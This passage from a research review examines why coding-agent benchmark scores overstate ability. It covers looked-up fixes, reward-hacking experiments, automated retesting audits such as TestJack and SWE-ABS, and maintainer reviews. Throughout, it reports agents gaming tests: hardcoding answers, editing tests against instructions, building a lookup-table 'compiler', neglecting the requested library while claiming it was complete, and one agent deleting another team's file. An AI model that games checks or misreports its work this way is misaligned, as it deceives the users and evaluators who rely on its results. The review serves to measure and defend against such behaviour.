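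Researchers disagree about what counts as a shortcut, so the same run could be honest in one study and a shortcut in another. Gui considers it honest work when an agent views the full history with a routine command, even if later changes appear, because the agent may not be looking for the fix. Gui also accepts a fix that the model remembers from training. Ludwig and colleagues treat code written from memory as a shortcut, but they allow an agent to think about what the project's developers might have done.

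NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, searched its own records and found models that had looked up answers to cybersecurity exercises. For measurement, NIST considers whether a solution went against the evaluator's intent, even if no written rule forbade it, and avoids the question of what the agent understood. It adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

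A benchmark score is more useful when it reflects how well an agent handles bugs that nobody has fixed. On such a bug, the agent can consult documentation and study related programs, but it cannot copy a merged fix. A benchmark that allows such copying will overstate how well the agent handles new bugs, whether or not the copying is considered dishonest. But a company that mostly applies existing fixes to older versions of its software may want to measure how well an agent finds those fixes.

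Testers can also tell agents what counts as cheating. Poolside added a sentence to the tasks in Pro that forbade using online solutions or hints specific to the task and copying from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on a model especially prone to such copying, the instruction reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adams and colleagues say an explicit rule also makes it fair to penalise an agent that breaks it, because the agent can no longer be excused by a vague request.

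Ludwig and colleagues tried a longer rule that limited agents to the repository they were given and banned upstream code, later history, memorised solutions and local copies. With the rule and open internet access, the three models scored 73.4%, 75.3% and 76.9% on Multilingual, compared with 71.2%, 75.1% and 76.9% in sealed runs without the rule. The share of runs that passed with outside help fell to 3–6%. The rule and sealing discouraged look-ups in different ways but produced nearly the same scores, which is good evidence that the higher scores in open runs without the rule depended on look-ups.

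General appeals to honesty have worked less well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, in which a model exploited loopholes in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the model was told not to cheat, and it was 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR's test used a different model and kind of task, but its instructions were also much vaguer than the NVIDIA team's, which listed the sources that agents could not use.

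## Experiments on agents that satisfy the tests and not the request

An agent that cannot look up the fix can still pass a task by writing code that satisfies the tests but not the request. Several research teams have designed experiments to measure how often this happens.

### Reward hacking and honest mistakes

*Reward hacking* means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In coding, the reward is usually for passing a set of tests. An agent can earn it by writing special cases for the tested inputs, building only the parts that the tests check, or interfering with the tests or the grader. Many researchers also count copying a known fix as reward hacking.

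Suppose a task requires a function that identifies leap years, and the tests check 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that returns "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else passes, but it is useless. A function that returns "yes" for every year divisible by four also passes, although it is wrong about 1900, probably because its author forgot the rule about centuries. Both are false passes, but only the first, which special-cases the tested years, is reward hacking.

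The score is equally wrong whether the agent made an honest mistake or deliberately took a shortcut. The difference still matters for predicting what an agent will do elsewhere, because better tests might catch the mistake but prompt the shortcut-taking agent to look for a new shortcut. It is often hard to tell the two apart from the finished code alone.

### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by having a model alter the tests in SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench so that no solution that follows the request can pass. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both the right value and a wrong one. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any altered tests that the gold patch or the untouched code could pass. The final set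 has 349 tasks from Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions.

Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with a report of what had failed. They were instructed not to change the tests or tailor the code to them, and to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the request.

The team tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions and o3 passed 49%. The one-off versions may be easier to cheat on because an agent only has to implement the wrong behaviour, while the conflicting versions require a trick. The models cheated much less on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

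One altered Django test expected the same error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 passed it by creating a type of object that counts as equal to any string. Claude models mostly edited the tests, even though they were told not to.

An agent that passes the altered tests has always broken the instructions, but not always on purpose. In another Django task, the instructions were to stop using two outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. Opus 4.1 followed the test and said it was preserving compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

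Several changes reduced the cheating:

- **Hiding the tests** cut it almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks.
- **Making the tests read-only** avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases.
- **Letting the agent stop** and flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped Opus 4.1 much less.
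- **Stricter instructions** cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks they made less difference, with a fall from 66% to 54%.

The 76% and 54% figures apply better to everyday programming, where an agent can usually see and run the tests. They do not describe how agents earn their published SWE-bench scores, because SWE-bench normally hides its tests.

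Agents may also cheat more when they see others do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

### Visible tests and withheld tests

Most test suites are not contradictory, only incomplete. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far an agent's success on tests it can see carries over to tests it cannot. They wrote 30 tasks that involve building a whole program, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately. The withheld tests combine the same features, as a real user would, and add no new requirements. The measure is a simple subtraction:

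gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on withheld tests

The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with six other models. Each wrote a program and revised it repeatedly, while separate search software chose which version to develop further.

Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so the differences between them showed up mainly on the withheld tests. Claude Code's gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points, whichever search method the team used. Gaps also tended to be wider on larger programs. The largest was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

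In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. The search software chose the lookup table because it selected versions by their score on the visible tests.

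Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and withheld test scores reward hacking, which goes too far. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent that tried honestly and fell short would also have a gap. In one database program, each type of query worked alone, but queries that combined them failed because the parts did not share information. The program passed every visible test and 35% of the withheld ones, and the team does not consider the failure deliberate. When they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures like this were common. Less capable models had larger gaps, which also fits honest error. The gap is better evidence of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat.

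Adding visible tests that combined features shrank the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed it on several others. Giving agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap either.

### Requests that ask for more than the tests check

A request can also include something that the tests do not check. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot agent a data table built with the web framework React and asked it to rebuild the table in another framework, Angular, as a library of reusable parts. They ran the agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The 222 tests operate the table in a browser, so they need a small demo application that displays it. An agent can therefore pass by putting the working code in the demo and leaving the library unused.

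In some runs the agents had no access to the tests. In others they could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. Half of those runs included a warning to treat the tests as a development aid, not the goal. Afterwards, the team checked whether the demo used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving between cells.

| Model | Access to tests | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a working feature outside the library |
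|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with warning | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without warning | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with warning | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without warning | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

To confirm the result, the team replaced parts of the libraries with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the library's resizing code was never used. In a Claude run that did use its library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Another GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with no library.

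When the agents worked without the tests, they built real libraries with missing behaviour. Giving them the tests raised the score because they fixed that behaviour, but they often neglected the library, which made the work worse in a way the client had explicitly ruled out.

The warning may have helped Claude, but three runs per condition are too few to be sure, and the team changed other parts of the instructions at the same time. The warning did little for GPT-5.5. In that model's only run with a warning and a working library, the agent never ran the tests.

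Ma and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from reward hacking because the tests were accurate and the agents did not exploit a flaw in them. Under the broader definition used here, building only what the tests check can still count as reward hacking if the agent knew it was leaving out part of the request. The evidence that agents knew this is mixed. One GPT-5.5 agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it left out the rest deliberately. But its final message described a complete library, so it may not have noticed what was missing.

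### Rates on ordinary tasks

Other studies count how often agents cheat on tasks they can complete honestly. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 20 large projects, such as rewriting the server software Kubernetes in another programming language. Each combination attempted each project five times, for a total of 1,300 trials, and the time limits ranged from two to ten hours.

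The team reviewed every trial with the help of a language model. In 13.8% of trials, the agent appeared to attempt an exploit, such as probing the grader or reading a solution file. In 10.2%, or 132 trials, it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the grader. None of these attempts earned a pass, because the team had designed the tasks and graders to resist them.

The rate of submitted bypasses was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The scaffold may matter too. In a subset of failed trials, the team classed 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in the open-source scaffold Terminus 2 as reward hacking, compared with 24% in Codex.

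Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the review can find only exploits that leave a trace. The finding that no exploit succeeded has the same limitation, since an exploit that fooled both the grader and the reviewers would look like an honest pass. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, model-based reviewers caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. NIST likewise presents the counts from its review of past runs as detections by its current tool, not as a measure of how any model behaves in general. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids relying on model-based reviewers by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks and using a program to detect when an agent takes them.

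The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security firm Gray Swan, covers newer models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the other extreme, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

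Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than passing tests dishonestly. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is a serious failure, but it does not show how often the same model would pass a coding benchmark's tests dishonestly.

### Why a cheating rate is not a measure of score inflation

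Even on a coding benchmark, a cheating rate of 10% does not mean that the score is 10 points too high. As with looked-up fixes, the agent might have passed without the shortcut, and here the grader may also reject the cheat. Let *r* be the share of trials in which the agent submits a cheat, *p* the share of those that the grader accepts, and *q* the share of them that the agent would have passed with honest work. Then:

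change in score due to cheating = *r*(*p* − *q*)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent cheats in 10 of 100 trials and the grader accepts six of the cheats. If the agent would have passed four of those ten trials by working honestly, cheating raises its score by two percentage points. If the grader rejects all ten cheats, cheating lowers the score by four points. None of the 132 bypasses in SWE-Marathon received a pass, so they cannot have raised any score and may have lowered some.

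In ImpossibleBench, *q* is zero because no honest solution can pass, so every successful cheat adds to the score. This isn't true of ordinary tasks, where an agent that cheats might have passed honestly. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks, and agents are most likely to solve the original versions of those tasks honestly.

The formula also helps interpret demonstrations that a grader is insecure. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a program that solved no tasks got full or nearly full marks on several agent benchmarks in April 2026, because their graders trusted the agent's environment. This shows that *p* can be close to 1 on those benchmarks, but it doesn't measure *r*. The agents on the leaderboards may not have used such exploits, and only the records of their runs could show whether any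 did.

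## Retesting accepted changes: how many passes are false

Retesting changes that have already passed a benchmark is a more direct way to find false passes than counting cheats, which misses honest errors. Researchers first did this by hand, and most now use tests written by language models. They estimate that between 1% and 22% of passes on SWE-bench Verified are false, and the range is wide partly because they disagree about when a change is wrong.

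### The first checks

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a program that runs solutions to HumanEval's short problems on many more inputs. A language model writes some of the inputs, and the program makes others by altering existing ones, for example by repeating an item in a list. The new inputs exposed wrong code that had passed the original tests. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), the added inputs lowered the pass rates of 14 models by up to 15%.

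This works well when each problem asks for a single function, because a new test needs only a new input. A test for a SWE-bench task may have to set up a database or import code from several parts of a project.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) took 251 changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, all from GPT-4 in an early scaffold called SWE-agent, and compared them by hand with the gold patches. In 82 cases (33%), they found the solution in the issue or in the comments below it. They blamed weak tests for another 78 passes (31%). Of these, 32 were wrong, 37 were incomplete and nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. They judged the other 91 correct.

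The team reports that removing the leaks and the weak-test passes cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. That drop overstates the problem because the team assumed that agents receive the comments on an issue, which they do not in the standard set-up. A solution that appeared only in the comments could not have helped the agent, and the team does not say how many of the 82 leaks were of this kind.

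The two scores also count different sets of changes. The 12.47% score counts 286 changes recorded as passes, including 35 that the team left out of its review because the logs did not show that every test had passed. Removing only the weak-test passes from the 251 reviewed changes lowers the score from 10.9% to 7.5%.

Manual review can also go wrong. One fix the team calls incorrect is an agent's change to Django that lets programmers loop through an ordered set backwards. The team writes that the gold patch reverses a whole dictionary while the agent's change reverses only its keys, so the outputs differ. But in Python, reversing a dictionary produces its keys in reverse order, so the two versions should behave alike, and running both would have shown whether they do.

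### Comparing changes with the gold patch

Two teams ran both the gold patch and the agent's change in 2025. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose where a project needed new tests and write them. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

One task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, handle missing data in *x* and *y*. The original test has missing data in both, and an agent from IBM passed it with code that raises an error if only one has missing data.

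The new tests showed that the original tests were inadequate for 36 tasks across SWE-bench Lite and Verified. The team counts 345 false passes in total, but many came from a fault in the grader, which misread test results that spanned two lines of its log. On Verified, the new tests exposed 92 false passes and a corrected log reader exposed 79, for a total of 169 after removing duplicates. The effect on scores was small. The leading agent, from Amazon, fell from 55.0% to 53.6%.

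*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied 877 passes on Verified from three agents. The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, which the benchmark does not do. On average, 7.8% of the passes failed a test that the gold patch passed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points. This is strong evidence of false passes, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

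The team then built PatchDiff, which has a language model write tests that pass on either the gold patch or the agent's change and fail on the other. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passes. In one case, a SymPy user had reported that creating a point with `evaluate` turned off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were integers. The agent's change skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever `evaluate` was off. This removed the error but also let through points with imaginary coordinates, which the gold patch still rejects.

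A change can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so the researchers reviewed 77 of the differing changes by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51, often because the request was too vague. Counting only the certain cases, they estimate that 11.0% of all passes are wrong, which raises the agents' scores by about six points. If all the undecided changes were wrong too, the same method would give an estimate of at least 28%.

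### Writing wrong patches to find weak tests

Boxi Yu, who led UTBoost, later helped develop a more aggressive method, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It used GPT-5 to write tests for each task and then rewrite any that required details of the gold patch. It also added tests for lines near the change that existing tests did not run.

Next, GPT-5 wrote altered versions of the gold patch that still passed the original tests, and three models voted on whether each version did the same thing as the gold patch. GPT-5 then added a test whenever a wrong version passed the new tests, and loosened any test that an equivalent version failed. After this second stage, the tests caught at least one agent's change in 251 tasks, up from 198. That is just over half of the tasks in Verified.

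The final tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 passes from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025, while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same passes (1.0%). The first-place agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth. In a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, agents lost an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so the harder benchmark did not have stricter tests.

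The researchers also inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks in Verified. In 53 tasks, some tests still required details of the gold patch, so the researchers corrected those tests before calculating these results. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely lowers the number of rejected passes to 1,683 (15.2%).

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one task, Django must pass a password to a database program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The new test uses a non-text password, such as a number, and rejects 25 changes that do not convert it. Careful programmers might convert it, but the request, as the team summarises it, does not mention non-text passwords.

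### How TestJack audits a pass

TestJack is an attempt to deal with this problem by tying every new test to the request. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, also write tests for each agent's change separately, so that the tests can target faults that nobody anticipated. An auditing agent, which runs on GPT-5.5, works through four steps for each pass:

1. It prepares three copies of the project, one with the agent's change, one with the gold patch and one with neither. Any hidden test that passes on the unmodified copy is no evidence that the change works.
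2. It splits the request into separate requirements and notes which of them the hidden tests check.
3. It looks for likely faults in the change, such as code that the hidden tests never run, special treatment of tested inputs and requirements that the change does not meet.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test of the requirement. It keeps the test only if the gold patch passes and the agent's change fails.

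A second agent then compares each test with the request. It is not allowed to infer requirements from the gold patch, and it rejects any test that requires something the request does not. If at least one test remains, TestJack refutes the pass.

Yao and colleagues call a surviving test a *witness*. Let *P* be the request, *R* the original repository, *G* the gold patch and *s* the agent's change. *R*[*G*] is then the repository with the gold patch applied, and *R*[*s*] the repository with the agent's change. A test *t* is a witness against *s* if:

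*t* checks a requirement of *P*, and *t*(*R*[*G*]) = pass, and *t*(*R*[*s*]) = fail

A model needs both the request and the gold patch to write reliable tests. If it uses only the request, it may misunderstand the request or work out the wrong answer, and a correct change would then fail the faulty test. Running the test on the gold patch catches many of these errors. A model that uses only the gold patch may test choices that the request left open, such as the exact wording of an error message. Checking the test against the request is meant to remove such tests.

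The method assumes that the behaviour the hidden tests check is part of what the request requires, and that the gold patch does everything the request requires:

behaviour checked by the hidden tests ⊆ behaviour required by the request ⊆ behaviour of the gold patch

TestJack looks for faults in behaviour that the request requires but the hidden tests don't check. If the gold patch doesn't meet a requirement, TestJack discards valid tests of that requirement and may miss a false pass.

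### Three refuted passes

One refuted pass comes from a SWE-bench Pro task for Navidrome, a music server. The task is to record the image files for each album, which includes adding a database column and rescanning the music library. The hidden test checks only that a scan of one folder finds `cover.jpg`. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scanning code but never created the column, so the server had nowhere to store the results. TestJack's witness sets up a temporary database and looks for the column. Navidrome's own tests also fail on this change, but the benchmark does not run them. Wang, Pradel and Liu had found the same gap in SWE-bench Verified.

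In another Pro task, the agent has to move readers' notes between records in a library catalogue and report how many moves failed because of a conflict. The hidden test contains only one conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's code always reports one failure, however many conflicts there are, and cancels the whole operation instead of moving the notes that have no conflict. The request mentions "one failure" in an example, so Yao and colleagues do not treat the fixed count alone as proof of deliberate gaming. They show that the code is wrong partly by using a test with one conflicting note and one that could have moved.

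A third case, from the newly written tasks in DeepSWE, is harder to excuse. The hidden test checks that one compressed file is smaller than another. When the first file was too large, the agent's code cut bytes off the end until it was small enough, leaving it impossible to decompress.

### Results on five benchmarks

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passes and refuted 1,545 (34.4%), which lowered the overall score from 50.6% to 33.2%. For Verified and Pro, they ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each task in a minimal scaffold. For the other three benchmarks, they used published runs by several models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The audit covered 13 tasks from SkillsBench, a collection contributed by volunteers.

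The last column of the table gives an estimate of *w*, the false-pass rate in the score formula. The estimate counts every refuted pass as a failure and every other pass as a success.

| Benchmark | Passes refuted | Share of passes | Score before and after | Unsuccessful trials let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 61 of 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 10 of 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% | 25% |
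| SWE-bench Pro | 219 of 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 1,240 of 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 15 of 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% | 23% |
| All five | 1,545 of 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% | 26% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted passes. Without DeepSWE, TestJack refuted 305 of 1,639 passes, or 18.6%. The figure for SWE-Marathon comes from only two of that benchmark's 20 projects.

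### Why newer benchmarks fare worse

The high rates of false passes on DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon are surprising, because experts wrote their tests specifically to judge agents. Yao and colleagues conclude that careful test design has not solved the problem. DeepSWE's tests were meant to accept any valid implementation, but this may involve a trade-off, because a test that makes few demands is also easier for incomplete work to pass.

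Another possible explanation is that false passes make up more of the score when agents fail more often. The last column of the table shows that the original tests let through about a quarter of the unsuccessful trials on all five benchmarks, so by this measure the tests in the newer benchmarks are about as strong as those in Verified. But only 26% of trials were unsuccessful on Verified, compared with 74% on DeepSWE.

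Longer requests probably account for part of the difference in success. According to TestJack's instructions to its auditing agent, a request typically contains 15 to 60 separate requirements. Suppose an agent meets each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others. It will fully satisfy a request with five requirements in 90% of attempts, but one with 30 requirements in only 55%. Since a single violation is enough to refute a pass, an auditor has more chances to refute one when the request is long and precise.

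The comparison between Verified and Pro fits this explanation, and it is the fairest comparison in the study because the model, scaffold and number of trials per task were the same. Verified's requests are mostly short bug reports, while Pro's include lists of requirements that give an auditor more to check. A low refutation rate on Verified may therefore partly mean that its requests specify less behaviour.

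### How far to trust the refutations

The studies of Verified used different agents and methods, so one would not expect their results to match exactly:

| Study | Agents | Passes judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, by hand | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 22% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, all of the projects' own tests | Three agents | 8% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, with PatchDiff and manual review | Three agents | 11% |
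| Yu and colleagues, with UTBoost's tests | 30 agents | 1% |
| Yu and colleagues, with SWE-ABS | 30 agents | 20% |
| Yao and colleagues, with TestJack | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% |

The 22% figure represents 25 of only 112 passes, by an agent that failed most of the benchmark. The SWE-ABS figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three of the newer benchmarks, and their own audit confirmed only half of its 248 rejections. Agreement may be higher on Verified, where the SWE-ABS team corrected its tests by hand. Even so, about 10% seems a more reasonable estimate for Verified than 20%.

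TestJack's refutations need similar scrutiny. Language models write the tests and judge whether the request supports them. Running the tests on the gold patch helps guard against wrong answers, but it cannot show that the request required the tested behaviour, which depends on the second agent's reading. Yao and colleagues explain several refutations in detail but do not report how often human engineers agree with the verdicts.

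Requirements that the request only implies are the hardest to judge. Yao and colleagues judge them partly by the models' results. They attribute failures to the request, and do not count them against the agents, if more than half of the models with passes on the task mostly fail a test of the implied requirement. They treat the requirement as something a competent reader could infer if at least half of the models meet it. They do not apply this rule to requirements that the request states outright.

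A DeepSWE task shows why a rule like this is necessary. The request introduces a setting called `is_following_end` for a window that displays log messages, but does not say what the setting means. In the gold patch, it is true only if automatic scrolling is on and the window is at the end of the log. All 30 changes that passed treat it as true whenever the window is at the end. The two readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, and the hidden tests do not check that case at the start. TestJack produced a test that passes on the gold patch and fails on all 30 changes, even though they follow a reasonable reading of the request.

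Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the majority rule is a rough guide. Models trained on similar data may all miss a requirement that a human would find obvious, and applying the rule would then excuse their failures. The rule is also poorly suited to Verified and Pro, because the team tested only one model on them and that model forms a majority by itself.

A cheaper version of TestJack, used as a check on the full audit, first writes tests for gaps visible from the task alone. It then audits up to three randomly chosen passes per task and runs any witnesses it finds on all the other passes for that task. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, this cost $4,037, about 85% less than auditing every pass.

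The cheaper version refuted 1,863 of 2,931 passes, while the full audit refuted 1,265. They both refuted about 916 passes, which is 72.4% of the full audit's refutations but only 49.2% of the cheaper version's.

Those 947 passes cast doubt on TestJack's results. A witness is supposed to test a requirement of the task, so it should count equally against every change that fails it. If the shared tests are sound, the full audit missed hundreds of false passes. If they are not, a test can satisfy TestJack's checks without revealing a real fault, so some of the full audit's refutations may also be mistaken.

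Yao and colleagues mainly blame underspecified requests, which they found in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks and in both SWE-Marathon projects. That would explain many of the disagreements, but they do not report how many of the 947 refutations remain without those requests. Across the three benchmarks, the share of false passes could be as low as 31% if only the refutations on which both versions agree are right, or as high as 75% if all the refutations are right. It could be below 31% if both versions make the same mistakes.

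The audited scores also do not correct for false fails. TestJack examines only passes, so it can lower a score but never raise it. On Pro, it left 711 failed trials unchanged, although OpenAI's reviews of the tasks found many hidden tests that reject correct work. If 10% of those failed trials were correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would be about 41%, compared with the 36.4% that TestJack reports.

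Finally, there is no human baseline. TestJack discards every test that the gold patch fails, so the gold patch can never be refuted. A second programmer working from the same request would probably miss some requirements too, but nobody has measured how often. A refutation also doesn't show how serious a fault is. A missing database column makes a feature useless, while a fault that appears only under an unusual setting may matter to very few users. Project maintainers' judgments of such faults may differ from the results of an automated audit.

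### Passes reached by luck

A correct change can still be poor evidence of ability if the agent found it by chance. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps agents took and did not retest their code. It covered 1,136 passing runs by eight models in the OpenHands scaffold, on 47 tasks from Verified.

AgentLens labels each step of a run as exploring the code, changing it, checking the result or organising the work. It then merges other passing runs on the same task into a map of approaches that worked. A run scores higher if it resembles one of those approaches and moves in an orderly way from exploring to changing to checking. It scores lower if the agent keeps returning to earlier steps or repeats failed attempts. Sahoo and colleagues call the lowest-scoring passes "Lucky Passes", which make up 10.7% of all passes.

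The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Of the 122 lucky passes, 42 came from repeated trial and error and 41 from changes that seemed incomplete. In 19, the agent made a short change without checking it. Another 15 took an unusual but valid route, and five involved long, unfocused exploration.

Lucky passes should not be subtracted from an agent's score as false passes. Sahoo and colleagues describe them as correct patches reached through a weak process, and AgentLens does not test whether the code is wrong. Only the 41 changes that appear incomplete, 3.6% of all passes, may be false passes, and the evidence for this is their limited overlap with other solutions.

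The label "lucky" is also too strong for some of the other passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lucky rate of 18.7% and produced a disproportionate number of the short, unchecked changes. A programmer who recognises a simple bug might also fix it in one line without running the tests, which is risky but can reflect skill as much as luck. Running the same agent on the same task several times would be a better test of luck, since an agent that passed by chance should often fail on later attempts.

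## Maintainers' reviews: passing tests and producing a usable change

Extra tests can show that a change misbehaves, but not that a project's maintainers would want it. Maintainers reviewing a pull request also read the code, because they may have to keep it working for years.

Maintainers check whether a change repairs the cause of a bug or only hides the symptom. The SymPy change that skipped the check for imaginary coordinates only hid the symptom, because it got rid of the user's error by removing a safeguard. Maintainers also check whether a change breaks parts of the program that the tests don't cover. They want code that other people can read, that follows the project's conventions and that leaves unrelated files alone. Many projects expect new tests with a fix, and updated documentation if users will notice the difference. An agent can neglect most of this without lowering its SWE-bench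 score, which depends only on the hidden tests.

### METR's blind review

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would reject changes that pass the benchmark's tests. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest.

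The changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's counts for the five models total 265 changes that passed the automated grader. The remaining 31 appear to be changes that failed it, which maintainers reviewed as a separate check.

METR put each change in a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainer either accepted the change or asked for revisions, gave the main reason, and estimated how close the change was to being mergeable. METR mixed in 47 of the human-written gold patches and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. Maintainers saw several versions of the same fix, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

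The reviews differed from ordinary ones. Projects normally run tests and style checks on every pull request automatically, but METR could not get these working on such old code, so it told the maintainers instead that the changes had passed an automated grader. METR also made two decisions that favour the agents. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write any, and it deleted debugging files that agents had left behind.

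### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, or 32 of 47, even though their own projects had merged every one. They did not think the others were bad. On average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the refusals seem to have been over details on which reviewers differ. METR therefore uses the 68% as a baseline and divides each model's result by it:

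adjusted merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted change / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment, because every gold patch passes the hidden tests.

The merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it after the adjustment (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes.

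Press accounts of the study gave different figures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that about half of the passing changes would never get merged, while LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the share between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. The adjustment for maintainers' usual strictness explains most of the discrepancy. The five models passed about 56% of their attempts, so an unadjusted difference of 34.9 points means that maintainers accepted changes on about 21% of attempts, or roughly 37% of the passing changes. Dividing by 0.68 to make the adjustment raises this to 55%, so maintainers would refuse the other 45% for reasons beyond their usual strictness.

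The baseline comes from only 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. METR did not include this uncertainty in its results. A baseline of 55% would shrink the 24-point difference to about 18 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30.

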